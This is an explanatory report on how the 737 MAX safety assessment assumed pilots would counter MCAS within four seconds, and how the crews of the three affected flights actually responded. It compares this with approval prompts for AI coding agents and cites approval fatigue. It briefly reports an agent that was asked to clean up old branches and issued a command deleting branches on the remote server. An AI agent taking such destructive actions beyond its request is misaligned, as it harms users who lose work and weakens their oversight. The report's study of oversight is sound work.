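# Assumed and actual human response: the 737 MAX certification and approval prompts for AI agents

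## What it means to count on a person as a safeguard

A human safeguard is a person whom a safety assessment relies on to prevent or limit harm. A pilot is one when an aircraft manufacturer accepts a possible control failure because it expects the crew to correct it. Other examples are a nuclear plant operator who has to turn a valve by hand after a fire and a programmer who has to approve each command before an AI system runs it. In each case, someone has written down or taken for granted that a person will catch the failure.

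Boeing made a claim of this kind when it sought approval for the 737 MAX airliner. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down movement within about four seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions Boeing had used to rate the hazard.

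### The steps of a human response

"The crew will correct it" combines several claims. First, a cue has to appear, such as a light, a sound, a change of force on the controls or a line of text on a screen. The person has to notice it, identify the problem behind it and choose the right action. Finally, the person has to complete that action in the time available, which runs from the start of the failure until correction can no longer prevent the harm. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a pilot may hear an alarm clearly but attribute it to the wrong fault.

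Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use almost the same sequence to estimate how often plant operators will fail at a task. Their method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a task into detection (noticing cues or gathering information), understanding (fitting the information together into a picture of the situation), decision-making and carrying out the action. It adds coordination when several teams share the work. A task fails if any of these functions that it requires fails. The method treats the cue as part of the conditions rather than as a human function, so it counts whether the information is available and reliable as one of three basic factors in the estimate, along with how familiar the scenario is and how complex the task is.

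Time runs through the whole sequence. Recognition time is the time from the start of a failure until the person knows that something is wrong and what it is. A pilot who has felt the nose drop but does not yet know why is still within the recognition time. Reaction time runs from recognition until the person begins the corrective action, and response time is the sum of the two. The correction then takes some time of its own. What remains is the time margin:

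time margin = time available − (recognition time + reaction time + time to complete the correction)

Suppose a failure leaves 30 seconds before the harm becomes unavoidable, and a person needs 8 seconds to recognise it, 2 to begin acting and 10 to finish. The margin is 10 seconds. If the same failure sets off several alarms at once and recognition takes 20 seconds, the person finishes 2 seconds too late, despite taking the right action just as quickly once they recognise the failure.

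None of these quantities is fixed, so a single successful trial proves less than it appears to. In its 2007 guidance on actions that operators carry out by hand after a fire, the NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that operators can diagnose the need for it and complete it in the time available, allowing for uncertainty about that time. To call the action reliable, the NRC also wants extra time for conditions the demonstration leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke that slows people down, or a slower crew. There should also be enough time to recover from an initial mistake.

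Getting this wrong matters because a human safeguard usually replaces hardware that somebody would otherwise have to install. Nuclear plants proposed operator actions in place of fire barriers or physical separation between duplicate sets of safety equipment, and the NRC notes that these protections are relatively reliable.

### How aircraft certification uses the claim

The same substitution happens in aviation, though less visibly. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes type certification as the review of engineering data, with inspections and tests, to certify that a new design meets regulatory requirements and minimum safety standards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. The manufacturer usually makes its case for an aircraft's systems through a safety assessment.

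Under FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance on such assessments, the work begins with a functional hazard assessment. This is the analysis that lists how each aircraft function can fail and rates how severe each failure would be. Engineers prepare it early, before the detailed safety analysis, and update it as the design develops. The severity rating is the hazard classification, and it sets how reliable the design must be. Boeing worked under the 1988 edition of the guidance, in which the FAA already described the governing principle as an inverse relationship between the severity of a failure and its probability. The 2024 edition puts it in these terms, leaving aside failures with no effect on safety:

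| Hazard classification | Effect of the failure | Probability allowed per flight hour | Usual depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | Appraisal of the design and installation |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | Often service history or a qualitative assessment |
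| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to work accurately or completely; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | Detailed safety analysis |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | Detailed safety analysis |

The permitted probability of a catastrophic failure is one ten-thousandth that of a major failure. Major failures may happen several times across a fleet, while a catastrophic one should not happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type.

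The ban on single failures matters even more for the design. If a function's failure would be catastrophic, a single faulty sensor must not be able to cause it, however rarely that sensor breaks. The designers have to add a second source of information, isolate the fault, or limit how much the function can do. If they rate the failure as major, the ban does not apply, and they may be able to keep a simpler system without redundancy and support it with only a qualitative argument that the failure is rare enough.

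The crew's response matters when a failure is classified, because it affects how severe the consequences are. The FAA therefore counts the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it among the factors that can reduce its severity. A confident statement about how pilots will respond can lower the severity rating, and the lower rating can remove the requirement for a second sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the software at issue in the two crashes as "major", and the NTSB found that this rating assumed a timely response by the pilots.

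The FAA attaches conditions to this credit. In the 2024 edition, it asks manufacturers that rely on crew action to verify that the system provides the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for sound system design. These conditions cover most of the steps of a human response.

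They do not produce a number, however. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the correction as made. The calculation can therefore include a failure rate for a sensor while assuming that the pilot succeeds. The NRC does consider it feasible to calculate the probability of human error, and publishes a method for doing so. A poorly founded estimate would be little better than none, but when analysts leave human error out of the calculation, they rely entirely on the judgement that the crew will recognise the failure.

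### MCAS and the approval prompt

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail, and its angle pushes the nose up or down. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting that angle until they no longer have to push or pull on the control column. The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned housings. During development, Boeing found that these tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Part of its remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer to push the nose down without a pilot command. According to the NTSB, the original version acted in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, when the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor rose above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches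 on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later. To prevent further movements, pilots had to complete the memorised runaway stabilizer procedure: hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, switch off the electric trim with two cutout switches, and trim by hand.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through its own sequence of actions, such as running commands or editing files. One example is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that takes requests in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asks by default for the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Such a request, called an approval prompt, halts an agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. It typically shows the proposed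 command or edit and offers a choice between yes and no. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. An approval prompt at that moment would have shown the user a short command, and the user would have had to recognize from it that the deletion reached beyond the local copy.

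People use the phrase "human in the loop" both for approval prompts and for an arrangement in which a person watches a running agent and can stop it. With an approval prompt, the agent waits however long the user takes to answer, and the user can refuse with a single keystroke. A person who watches a running agent is closer to the pilot's position, because each action goes ahead unless the person intervenes, and a deletion may finish before anyone has read the command. Users of Claude Code can also turn off every permission prompt, which leaves them with at best the watcher's role.

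Even with unlimited time to respond, users may not pay attention to approval prompts. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them and warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many routine prompts.

### Too slow, or unaware of the danger

A human safeguard can therefore fail in two ways. The person may recognise the danger and know what to do but finish too late, or may have enough time and still miss or misread the danger. If the person would have caught the failure given unlimited time, the problem was too little time; otherwise, more time would not have helped.

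The NRC builds this separation into its arithmetic. It writes the probability that a human action fails as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure, assuming there is enough time. It covers errors in detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination. Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Both times are uncertain, so analysts calculate Pt from a range of estimates for each. For example, if Pc were 0.10 and Pt were 0.05, the overall probability of failure would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 0.145. Even if the designers allowed enough time to reduce Pt to zero, the probability of failure would still be 0.10.

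The NRC lists time pressure and stress among the factors that make cognitive errors more likely. It adds that the pressure people feel depends on how they perceive the situation and may not reflect how much time they have. A person who feels hurried may misread a cue that a calmer person would have understood in the same amount of time.

The two failures still need different remedies. More time, or a failure that develops more slowly, helps a person who responds too slowly. A person who does not recognise the danger needs a clearer cue, better training, or a design that does not depend on recognition. An approval prompt removes almost all of the time problem but does not help the person recognise the danger. MCAS gave pilots both problems, because they had to identify the fault while the stabilizer was moving. This report checks the 737 MAX assessment and the approval prompt for each kind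 of failure.

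## The pilot response assumed in the 737 MAX safety assessment

To rate the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation, Boeing had to predict what the crew would do about it. It used general assumptions that it applied to flight control failures on all its models, and it reported four of them to the NTSB:

1. Pilots readily recognise a movement that they did not command. They can counteract it by moving the flight controls in the usual way, without a specific procedure.
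2. Counteracting the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce or remove any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. The crew follows the procedures it has memorised in training to deal with the failure.

Boeing thus assumed both that pilots would need no specific procedure and that they would follow a memorised one. These assumptions are consistent if the pilot first steadies the aircraft with the column or the trim switches, then uses the runaway stabilizer procedure to stop the stabilizer's movement permanently.

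### The rules behind the assumptions

The assumptions drew on two federal rules, 14 CFR 25.671 on control systems in general and 14 CFR 25.672 on automatic and stability augmentation systems. Under 25.672, a pilot must be able to make the initial correction to certain failures without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by overriding it with normal control movements. The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions consistent with these rules. However, 25.672 is a requirement for the aircraft, so a design can meet it even if many pilots would take a long time to realise that they need to act.

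Boeing took its assumption of immediate action from AC 25-7C, the FAA's flight test guide at the time. The relevant passage covers the forces a pilot feels after a configuration change, or after regaining control following a failure. The FAA assumes that the pilot will trim these forces away at once, so they do not last for any significant time. A pilot who is regaining control has already noticed the failure and begun to respond, so the passage is weak support for predicting how soon a pilot will do either.

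These assumptions led to the "major" rating for the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions in routine flying. The rating covered the case in which MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as its software allowed. In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing gave three reasons for the rating. Pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column growing heavier. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure. Engineers can check the claim about level flight by calculation or in a test flight, but the other two depend on what the crew notices and how they interpret it.

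Boeing gave an MCAS failure the more severe rating of "hazardous" in rarer flight conditions, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had set up this review after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ was enough to meet the limit for a hazardous failure:

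10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

A "major" rating already requires about 10⁻⁵, so on these figures the more severe rating did not require more reliable equipment. The reviewers objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly and that manufacturers do not normally use it to show compliance with the system safety rule.

### Where the four seconds came from

The four seconds come from FAA guidance for test flights, not from the four assumptions, which give no times in seconds. On these flights, pilots deliberately trigger a failure and then wait before correcting it, often allowing one second for recognition and three for reaction. They wait because they expect a particular failure and have the right correction ready, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect a failure.

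The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. Test pilots are told to follow the four-second timing during a test flight, but a safety assessment uses it to predict how people who have received no such instruction will respond.

The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA's times and could not tell what the agency had based them on. They traced the three-second reaction time to guidance on autopilots, such as the FAA's circular of July 1968. Crews at that time monitored the autopilot constantly. The reviewers argued that as automation became more reliable and cockpit alerts improved, it may no longer have been safe to assume such close attention. In Boeing's favour, MCAS, unlike an autopilot, acted only in manual flight, when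 the pilot is holding the column and can feel the force change. That helps a pilot notice the movement, but not necessarily identify its cause.

The FAA accepted that recognition time depends on the kind of failure, but manufacturers had to give a specific justification for their figure only if it was below one second. This discouraged the most optimistic assumptions, but manufacturers still did not have to show that one second was enough for a failure that is hard to identify. The reviewers doubted that manufacturers were following the spirit of the guidance and pointed to experiments in which private and airline pilots had taken much longer.

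### How far the stabilizer moves in four seconds

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would therefore move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

The assumed four-second pilot response mattered more once Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer further. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that MCAS could at first move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of this size. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

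| Case | Rate (degrees per second) | Time (seconds) | Movement (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate out-of-trim test | 0.20 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Uninterrupted MCAS activation, original limit | 0.27 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| MCAS activation stopped after the assumed response time | 0.27 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Uninterrupted MCAS activation, limit from March 2016 | 0.27 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

At this rate, MCAS would have reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees in about 2.2 seconds, before a pilot who needed four seconds to respond could have shortened the movement. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, an activation could continue for more than nine seconds, which matches the first activations of 9 and 10 seconds on the accident flights. The assumption about the pilot therefore became much more important to the outcome, because a pilot who responded in four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and one who did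 not respond in time would have to correct 2.5.

The NTSB reports that after the change, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator and Boeing kept the same classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the written system safety assessment did not go beyond a software version that contained only the high-speed settings. Boeing considered high-speed flight the critical case and saw no need to revise the document when it added the low-speed settings. This was partly reasonable, because a given stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed, but the new limit allowed a movement four times as large.

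Boeing also had to show that the aircraft handled acceptably when out of trim. The rule for this test, 14 CFR 25.255, prescribes three seconds of trim movement before the pilot reacts. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate with the flaps up, 0.2 degrees per second, and so tested the aircraft at 0.6 degrees out of trim. At the MCAS rate, three seconds would have produced about 0.8 degrees. The 0.6 degrees tested was a little over half the movement Boeing expected if the pilot took four seconds to respond, and about a quarter of a full MCAS activation. The reviewers questioned whether a fixed three seconds suits automatic trim systems that rely on a pilot to notice and stop a failure.

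A late response also makes the correction harder and slower, which further reduces the time margin. If the crew has switched off the electric trim, it has to turn a wheel by hand to bring the stabilizer back, and the force this takes grows with speed and with the distance from trim. The reviewers warned that the force could become significant if a pilot reasonably took longer to respond than assumed.

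### What the simulator test left out

Boeing checked its hazard ratings with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at a rate and for a duration consistent with MCAS. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. Boeing did not simulate the failures that could trigger MCAS. It told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever the cause.

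One such failure was a false high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which occurred on both accident flights. A false reading can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Neither the test nor the safety assessment for the stabilizer trim included these warnings.

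The test was a reasonable check on the assumption that pilots had the skill and strength to hold the aircraft against the moving stabilizer, but a poor check on whether they would recognize the trim problem. The simulator gave no other alarms, so pilots had little reason to consider anything except the trim. A pilot with a false sensor reading would have to pick out the same movement among several warnings, some of which point to a different procedure.

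The manual trim wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the forces in the aircraft, as members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review found when they tried it in 2019. Pilots could not learn from the simulator how hard the wheel would be to turn after a late response.

Boeing's wider analysis of failures across the aircraft might have exposed the gap, but for the angle-of-attack sensors Boeing considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor is lost while the other gives a false reading. It had already rated this combination catastrophic and did not update the analysis after adding MCAS, so it did not examine what a single false reading would now do. It also carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a false reading, without formally validating them for the MAX, where such a reading could move the stabilizer.

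In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, alternating between flights. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published both exchanges, points out that MCAS did not shut down on either accident flight.

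Boeing also relied heavily on its own test pilots, whom the reviewers did not consider representative of airline pilots. Boeing expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous 737 model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737 and some new pilots went straight to it. The reviewers added that the assumption of immediate action does not account for differences in national licensing. The FAA requires pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience before joining a US airline, while some other countries let co-pilots start with a commercial licence and set no such minimum.

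### Why Boeing treated repeated activations as no worse than one

MCAS could activate again after a pilot had corrected it, so Boeing also had to consider repeated activations. It concluded that several were no worse than one. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing assumed that the crew would return the aircraft to a fully trimmed state after each activation, in line with the FAA's flight test guide. Each new activation would then start from the same position as the first.

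The conclusion follows if the crew reverses the whole movement every time. But suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back only 2.0. The aircraft is then 0.5 degrees out of trim when the next activation begins. If this happens five times, 2.5 degrees remain after the fifth correction, as much as after one full activation with no correction. The sixth activation then takes the total to 5 degrees. The aircraft can therefore end up further and further out of trim even if the crew responds quickly to every activation.

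Boeing had a warning of this before certification. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a test pilot reported on 13 June 2016 that MCAS had countered his attempts to trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. A week later, one engineer wrote that he did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The reasoning about repeated activations fails in that case.

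Engineers and pilots met on 22 June and dealt with the test pilot's complaint by deciding to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS would activate. They planned no more flight tests. They also discussed a false high reading from a sensor, but saw no need for a redesign because, according to their minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would be reacting to the same failure and MCAS was small in comparison. They therefore took the stick shaker acting alongside MCAS as a reason to worry less about MCAS, although it could make the trim movement harder for a crew to recognise.

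Boeing later told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged that this reasoning was in an email summarising the June meeting and not in the formal certification records. Indonesian accident investigators later tested repeated activations in a simulator and found that after two activations without pilot correction, the control column was too heavy to move.

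### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

By then Boeing had known for years that one of its pilots had taken much longer than four seconds to respond. The earliest record that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found is an email of 1 November 2012, in which a Boeing engineer discussed recent simulator sessions with two test pilots. The sessions included a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, which the pilot steadily tightens to increase the load on the aircraft.

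One pilot, working closely with a colleague, recognised the failure and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches, had less help trimming the nose up by hand, and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of the system would make pilots quick enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether the rating should be raised to "catastrophic" on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise the failure in time.

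A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out an MCAS that a single faulty sensor could set off.

Boeing classified the failure as "hazardous" in internal documents called coordination sheets, which set out the requirements for MCAS. According to these sheets, this classification applied if pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. Boeing put a typical reaction at about four seconds and considered a reaction of more than ten seconds catastrophic, because the crew could not then stop the aircraft from exceeding its safe speed. It repeated this in six versions of the sheets between July 2015 and June 2018, the last more than a year after the aircraft was certified.

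The rating therefore depended on training, but in March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots could still practise for a runaway stabilizer in general, but most of them lacked the knowledge of the system that the engineer had mentioned in his question.

The committee found no sign that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second result, although at least four of the employees who had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing said it could find no record of sharing any of the sheets with the agency. The head of the MAX programme and its chief project engineer both told the committee they had not known of the result. This fits a weakness that the Joint Authorities Technical Review identified in the process, in which the FAA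 received only a summary of the functional hazard assessment while Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in its internal sheets.

Two pilots are too few to show how many airline pilots would need ten seconds. According to the sheets, Boeing assessed the failure only in wind-up turns, which are far from the conditions of the accident flights. The committee describes the failure as an unwanted MCAS activation, but the sheets describe a runaway that lasted until the pilot reacted. If the stabilizer kept moving for ten seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, it moved 2.7 degrees, several times the original MCAS limit of 0.6 degrees, so the test may have been more severe than anything MCAS could do at the time. But after Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a single activation could move the stabilizer almost as far as the runaway that the slower pilot had failed to stop.

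One slow response showed that four seconds was not an upper limit, and it came from a test pilot in a simulator exercise meant to assess this kind of failure. Boeing could have tested more pilots, including airline pilots, or changed the design so that a ten-second response was still safe. Instead, it recorded four seconds as typical and kept the rating that depended on that figure.

### Boeing's defence

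Boeing says that it followed FAA guidance and used the same assumptions for all its models. The evidence largely supports the first claim. The NTSB agreed that the assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance, and was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on similar ones. The FAA reviewed MCAS after the first crash and, in a draft report that it never completed, noted gaps in the information from Boeing but found no failure to comply. Hart (2019), a former NTSB chairman who had led the joint review, said in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* that the standards had served the industry well for decades.

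This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Boeing invented a convenient number, and it makes the FAA partly responsible. The agency let manufacturers assume a correct response without clearly telling them how to account for several alerts at once. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory, and that manufacturers needed better ways to validate the responses they expected from crews.

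How Boeing applied the guidance is harder to defend. The FAA allowed manufacturers to assume an appropriate response partly on condition that they designed controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The system safety rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, also required them to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action it would have to take. Boeing did not evaluate all the alerts that could accompany an MCAS failure, so it had not examined the situation in which it expected pilots to respond.

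Boeing's use of the assumption across all models also does not show that it was valid for the MAX. An assumption that works for one system may fail for another that behaves differently, and a false sensor reading could have an effect on the MAX that it could not have on the previous 737. More broadly, Hart said that rules are less likely to cover every scenario as systems grow more complex, so a manufacturer can comply with all of them and still not ensure safety.

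The guidance also does not explain why Boeing departed from its own internal instructions for safe design, which called for removing a hazard, or reducing it through design features or warnings, before relying on the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that for MCAS, Boeing had made pilot action the main protection without first taking those steps. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that relied less on the crew, for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the control column.

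## What the pilots faced and what they did

A false angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS on three known airline flights. The first, a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, landed safely. The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with a different crew, as Lion Air 610, and crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All three crews faced other alarms as well as the stabilizer movement, whereas Boeing had presented the stabilizer movement alone in the simulator.

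### The three flights in seconds

The table below shows the time elapsed since the start of the first MCAS movement on each flight. The times for Lion Air 610 come from the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Those for Ethiopian 302 come from the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). For the earlier Lion Air flight, the NTSB gives the order of events but no clock times. A unit of trim is one degree of stabilizer angle, and a lower number means the stabilizer is pushing the nose further down.

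| | Earlier Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° too high | About 21° too high | Up to 59° too high |
| Stick shaker starts | During take-off | −118 s | −76 s |
| Other alerts | Airspeed and altitude disagreements, elevator feel light | First officer calls out airspeed disagreement at −109 s, altitude disagreement at −81 s | Master Caution at −72 s, airspeed and altitude disagreements at about −70 s |
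| First MCAS movement | 10 s | 10 s, from 6.1 to 3.8 units | 9 s, from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| First pilot trim after it began | Crew countered the movement | +11 s, back to 4.7 units | +14 s, back to 2.3 units |
| Cutout switches | Off after several activations, on again briefly, then off | Never used | Off at about +38 s, on again by +191 s |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed after about 9 minutes | Recording ends at +224 s |

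On the earlier flight, the captain noticed the stick shaker at about 400 feet. According to Leeham News' *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report*, he compared his displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. This freed him to watch the rest of the cockpit, and he saw the trim automatically running nose-down. He set the trim switches to cutout, then back to normal. The problem returned almost at once, so he cut out the trim again. The crew carried out three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and runaway stabilizer, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

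Almost a minute before MCAS began on Lion Air 610, the captain told the first officer to perform the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. About 20 seconds before MCAS began, the captain told him to take over the controls, and he answered "standby". The first officer was also talking to air traffic control, asking what altitude the radar showed and requesting a place to hold. The crew then retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act, and the captain was still flying when it did.

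Eight seconds into the first MCAS movement, the captain called for the flaps to be extended again, and three seconds later the crew trimmed nose-up for five seconds. Extending the flaps worked because it disabled MCAS, but the crew could not have learned this from their manuals or training. After almost two minutes they retracted the flaps again, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots trimmed against each movement but did not fully counter the last few. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer. KNKT found that the pilots had started the airspeed disagreement checklist and had not identified a runaway stabilizer.

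On Ethiopian 302, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The third attempt succeeded, and the autopilot stayed on for 32 seconds while the crew retracted the flaps. Four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, MCAS began moving the stabilizer. By the end of that movement the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force, but he trimmed for only two seconds. A second movement began 22 seconds after the start of the first. Six seconds later he began trimming against it and continued for nine seconds, which cut the movement short.

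At +35 seconds the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches kept MCAS's next command from moving the stabilizer, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The stabilizer was then at 2.3 units, only half its setting before MCAS first activated. For the next two and a half minutes the crew held the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported within seconds that it was not working. The crew then restored electric power to the trim and made two brief nose-up inputs. About five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer down to 1 unit, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

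### Which action counts as the response

How quickly these pilots responded depends on which action is counted. The captain of Ethiopian 302 was pulling back on the column during the first MCAS movement, as Boeing had expected a pilot to do. His first trim input came 14 seconds after the movement began, according to the EAIB's times. The NTSB, working from the preliminary report, put it about 3 seconds after the 9-second movement ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. On Lion Air 610, the first trim input came after 11 seconds. By all of these figures, MCAS had completed its movement before the pilots trimmed against it. A pilot who trimmed within the four seconds Boeing assumed would have stopped it at about 1.1 degrees.

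Starting to trim also left most of the correction to be done. With the flaps up, the pilots' electric trim moved the stabilizer at about 0.2 degrees per second, against 0.27 for MCAS. To undo a full activation, a pilot had to hold the switch for

2.5 ÷ 0.2 = 12.5 seconds

Boeing assumed that crews would restore full trim each time. A pilot who began trimming after four seconds would have needed about 5.4 seconds to do so. The Lion Air 610 crew trimmed for 5 seconds but recovered only 0.9 of the 2.3 units they had lost. The Ethiopian captain's first input recovered 0.2 of 2.5 units. His second fully countered the second movement but left most of the first uncorrected, so the aircraft stayed badly out of trim.

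*Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French investigation authority BEA, reports that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim until they had relieved the force. The crews also acknowledged that this much trimming was not very common in normal flight. Their reaction is fair evidence that the Ethiopian captain could have done more, but weaker evidence of what an unprepared crew would do, because anyone in a simulator session for an accident investigation expects a failure.

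Use of the runaway stabilizer procedure is a third measure. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches in about 38 seconds, the earlier Lion Air crew did so after several activations, and the crew of Lion Air 610 never did. The Lion Air 610 crew therefore responded more than 20 times if trim inputs are counted, but not at all if only the procedure is. Trim corrected the effect of one activation and the switches prevented the next, but a crew that used the switches too early lost the quickest way to make that correction.

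### How one false reading set off several alarms

The angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of the fuselage that turns with the airflow. Several of the aircraft's computers use its reading, so one bad value produced failures that looked separate. A stall warning computer calculated that the wing was close to a stall and shook the captain's column. The air data computers, which correct their pressure measurements for angle of attack, showed the captain an airspeed and altitude that were too low. The displays then warned that his values disagreed with the first officer's.

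| Cue | How the false reading caused it | Procedure it called for |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | Stall warning computer calculated a near-stall | Stall recovery: autopilot and autothrottle off, then lower the nose |
| IAS DISAGREE message | Captain's airspeed too low | Airspeed Unreliable: automation off, then set a fixed nose angle and thrust |
| ALT DISAGREE message | Captain's altitude too low | Altitude Disagree |
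| Uncommanded stabilizer movement | MCAS acted on the same reading | Runaway Stabilizer |

The uncommanded movement was the only one of these cues without its own alert. Pilots had to infer it from the trim wheel, the falling nose or the heavier column. The false reading made the heavier column a less reliable sign, because a stall warning also activates a system that increases the force needed to pull the column back, so a heavy column could have two causes. Leeham News reports that the first officer on the earlier Lion Air flight complained that the column was too heavy to hold.

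Stall recovery also prepares pilots poorly to notice an unwanted nose-down movement, because it involves lowering the nose. After the stick shaker started, the Ethiopian captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to about 7 or 8.

According to the BEA, the Master Caution on Ethiopian 302 came on because the sensor's vane broke off and severed the wires of its heater, which set off an anti-ice warning. The BEA attributes the break to an impact, most likely with a bird, and the NTSB agrees. The EAIB emphasises electrical and flight control faults in the weeks before the accident that a bird strike could not explain. The Lion Air sensor had a different defect, a 21-degree bias that the installation test in Denpasar had not detected.

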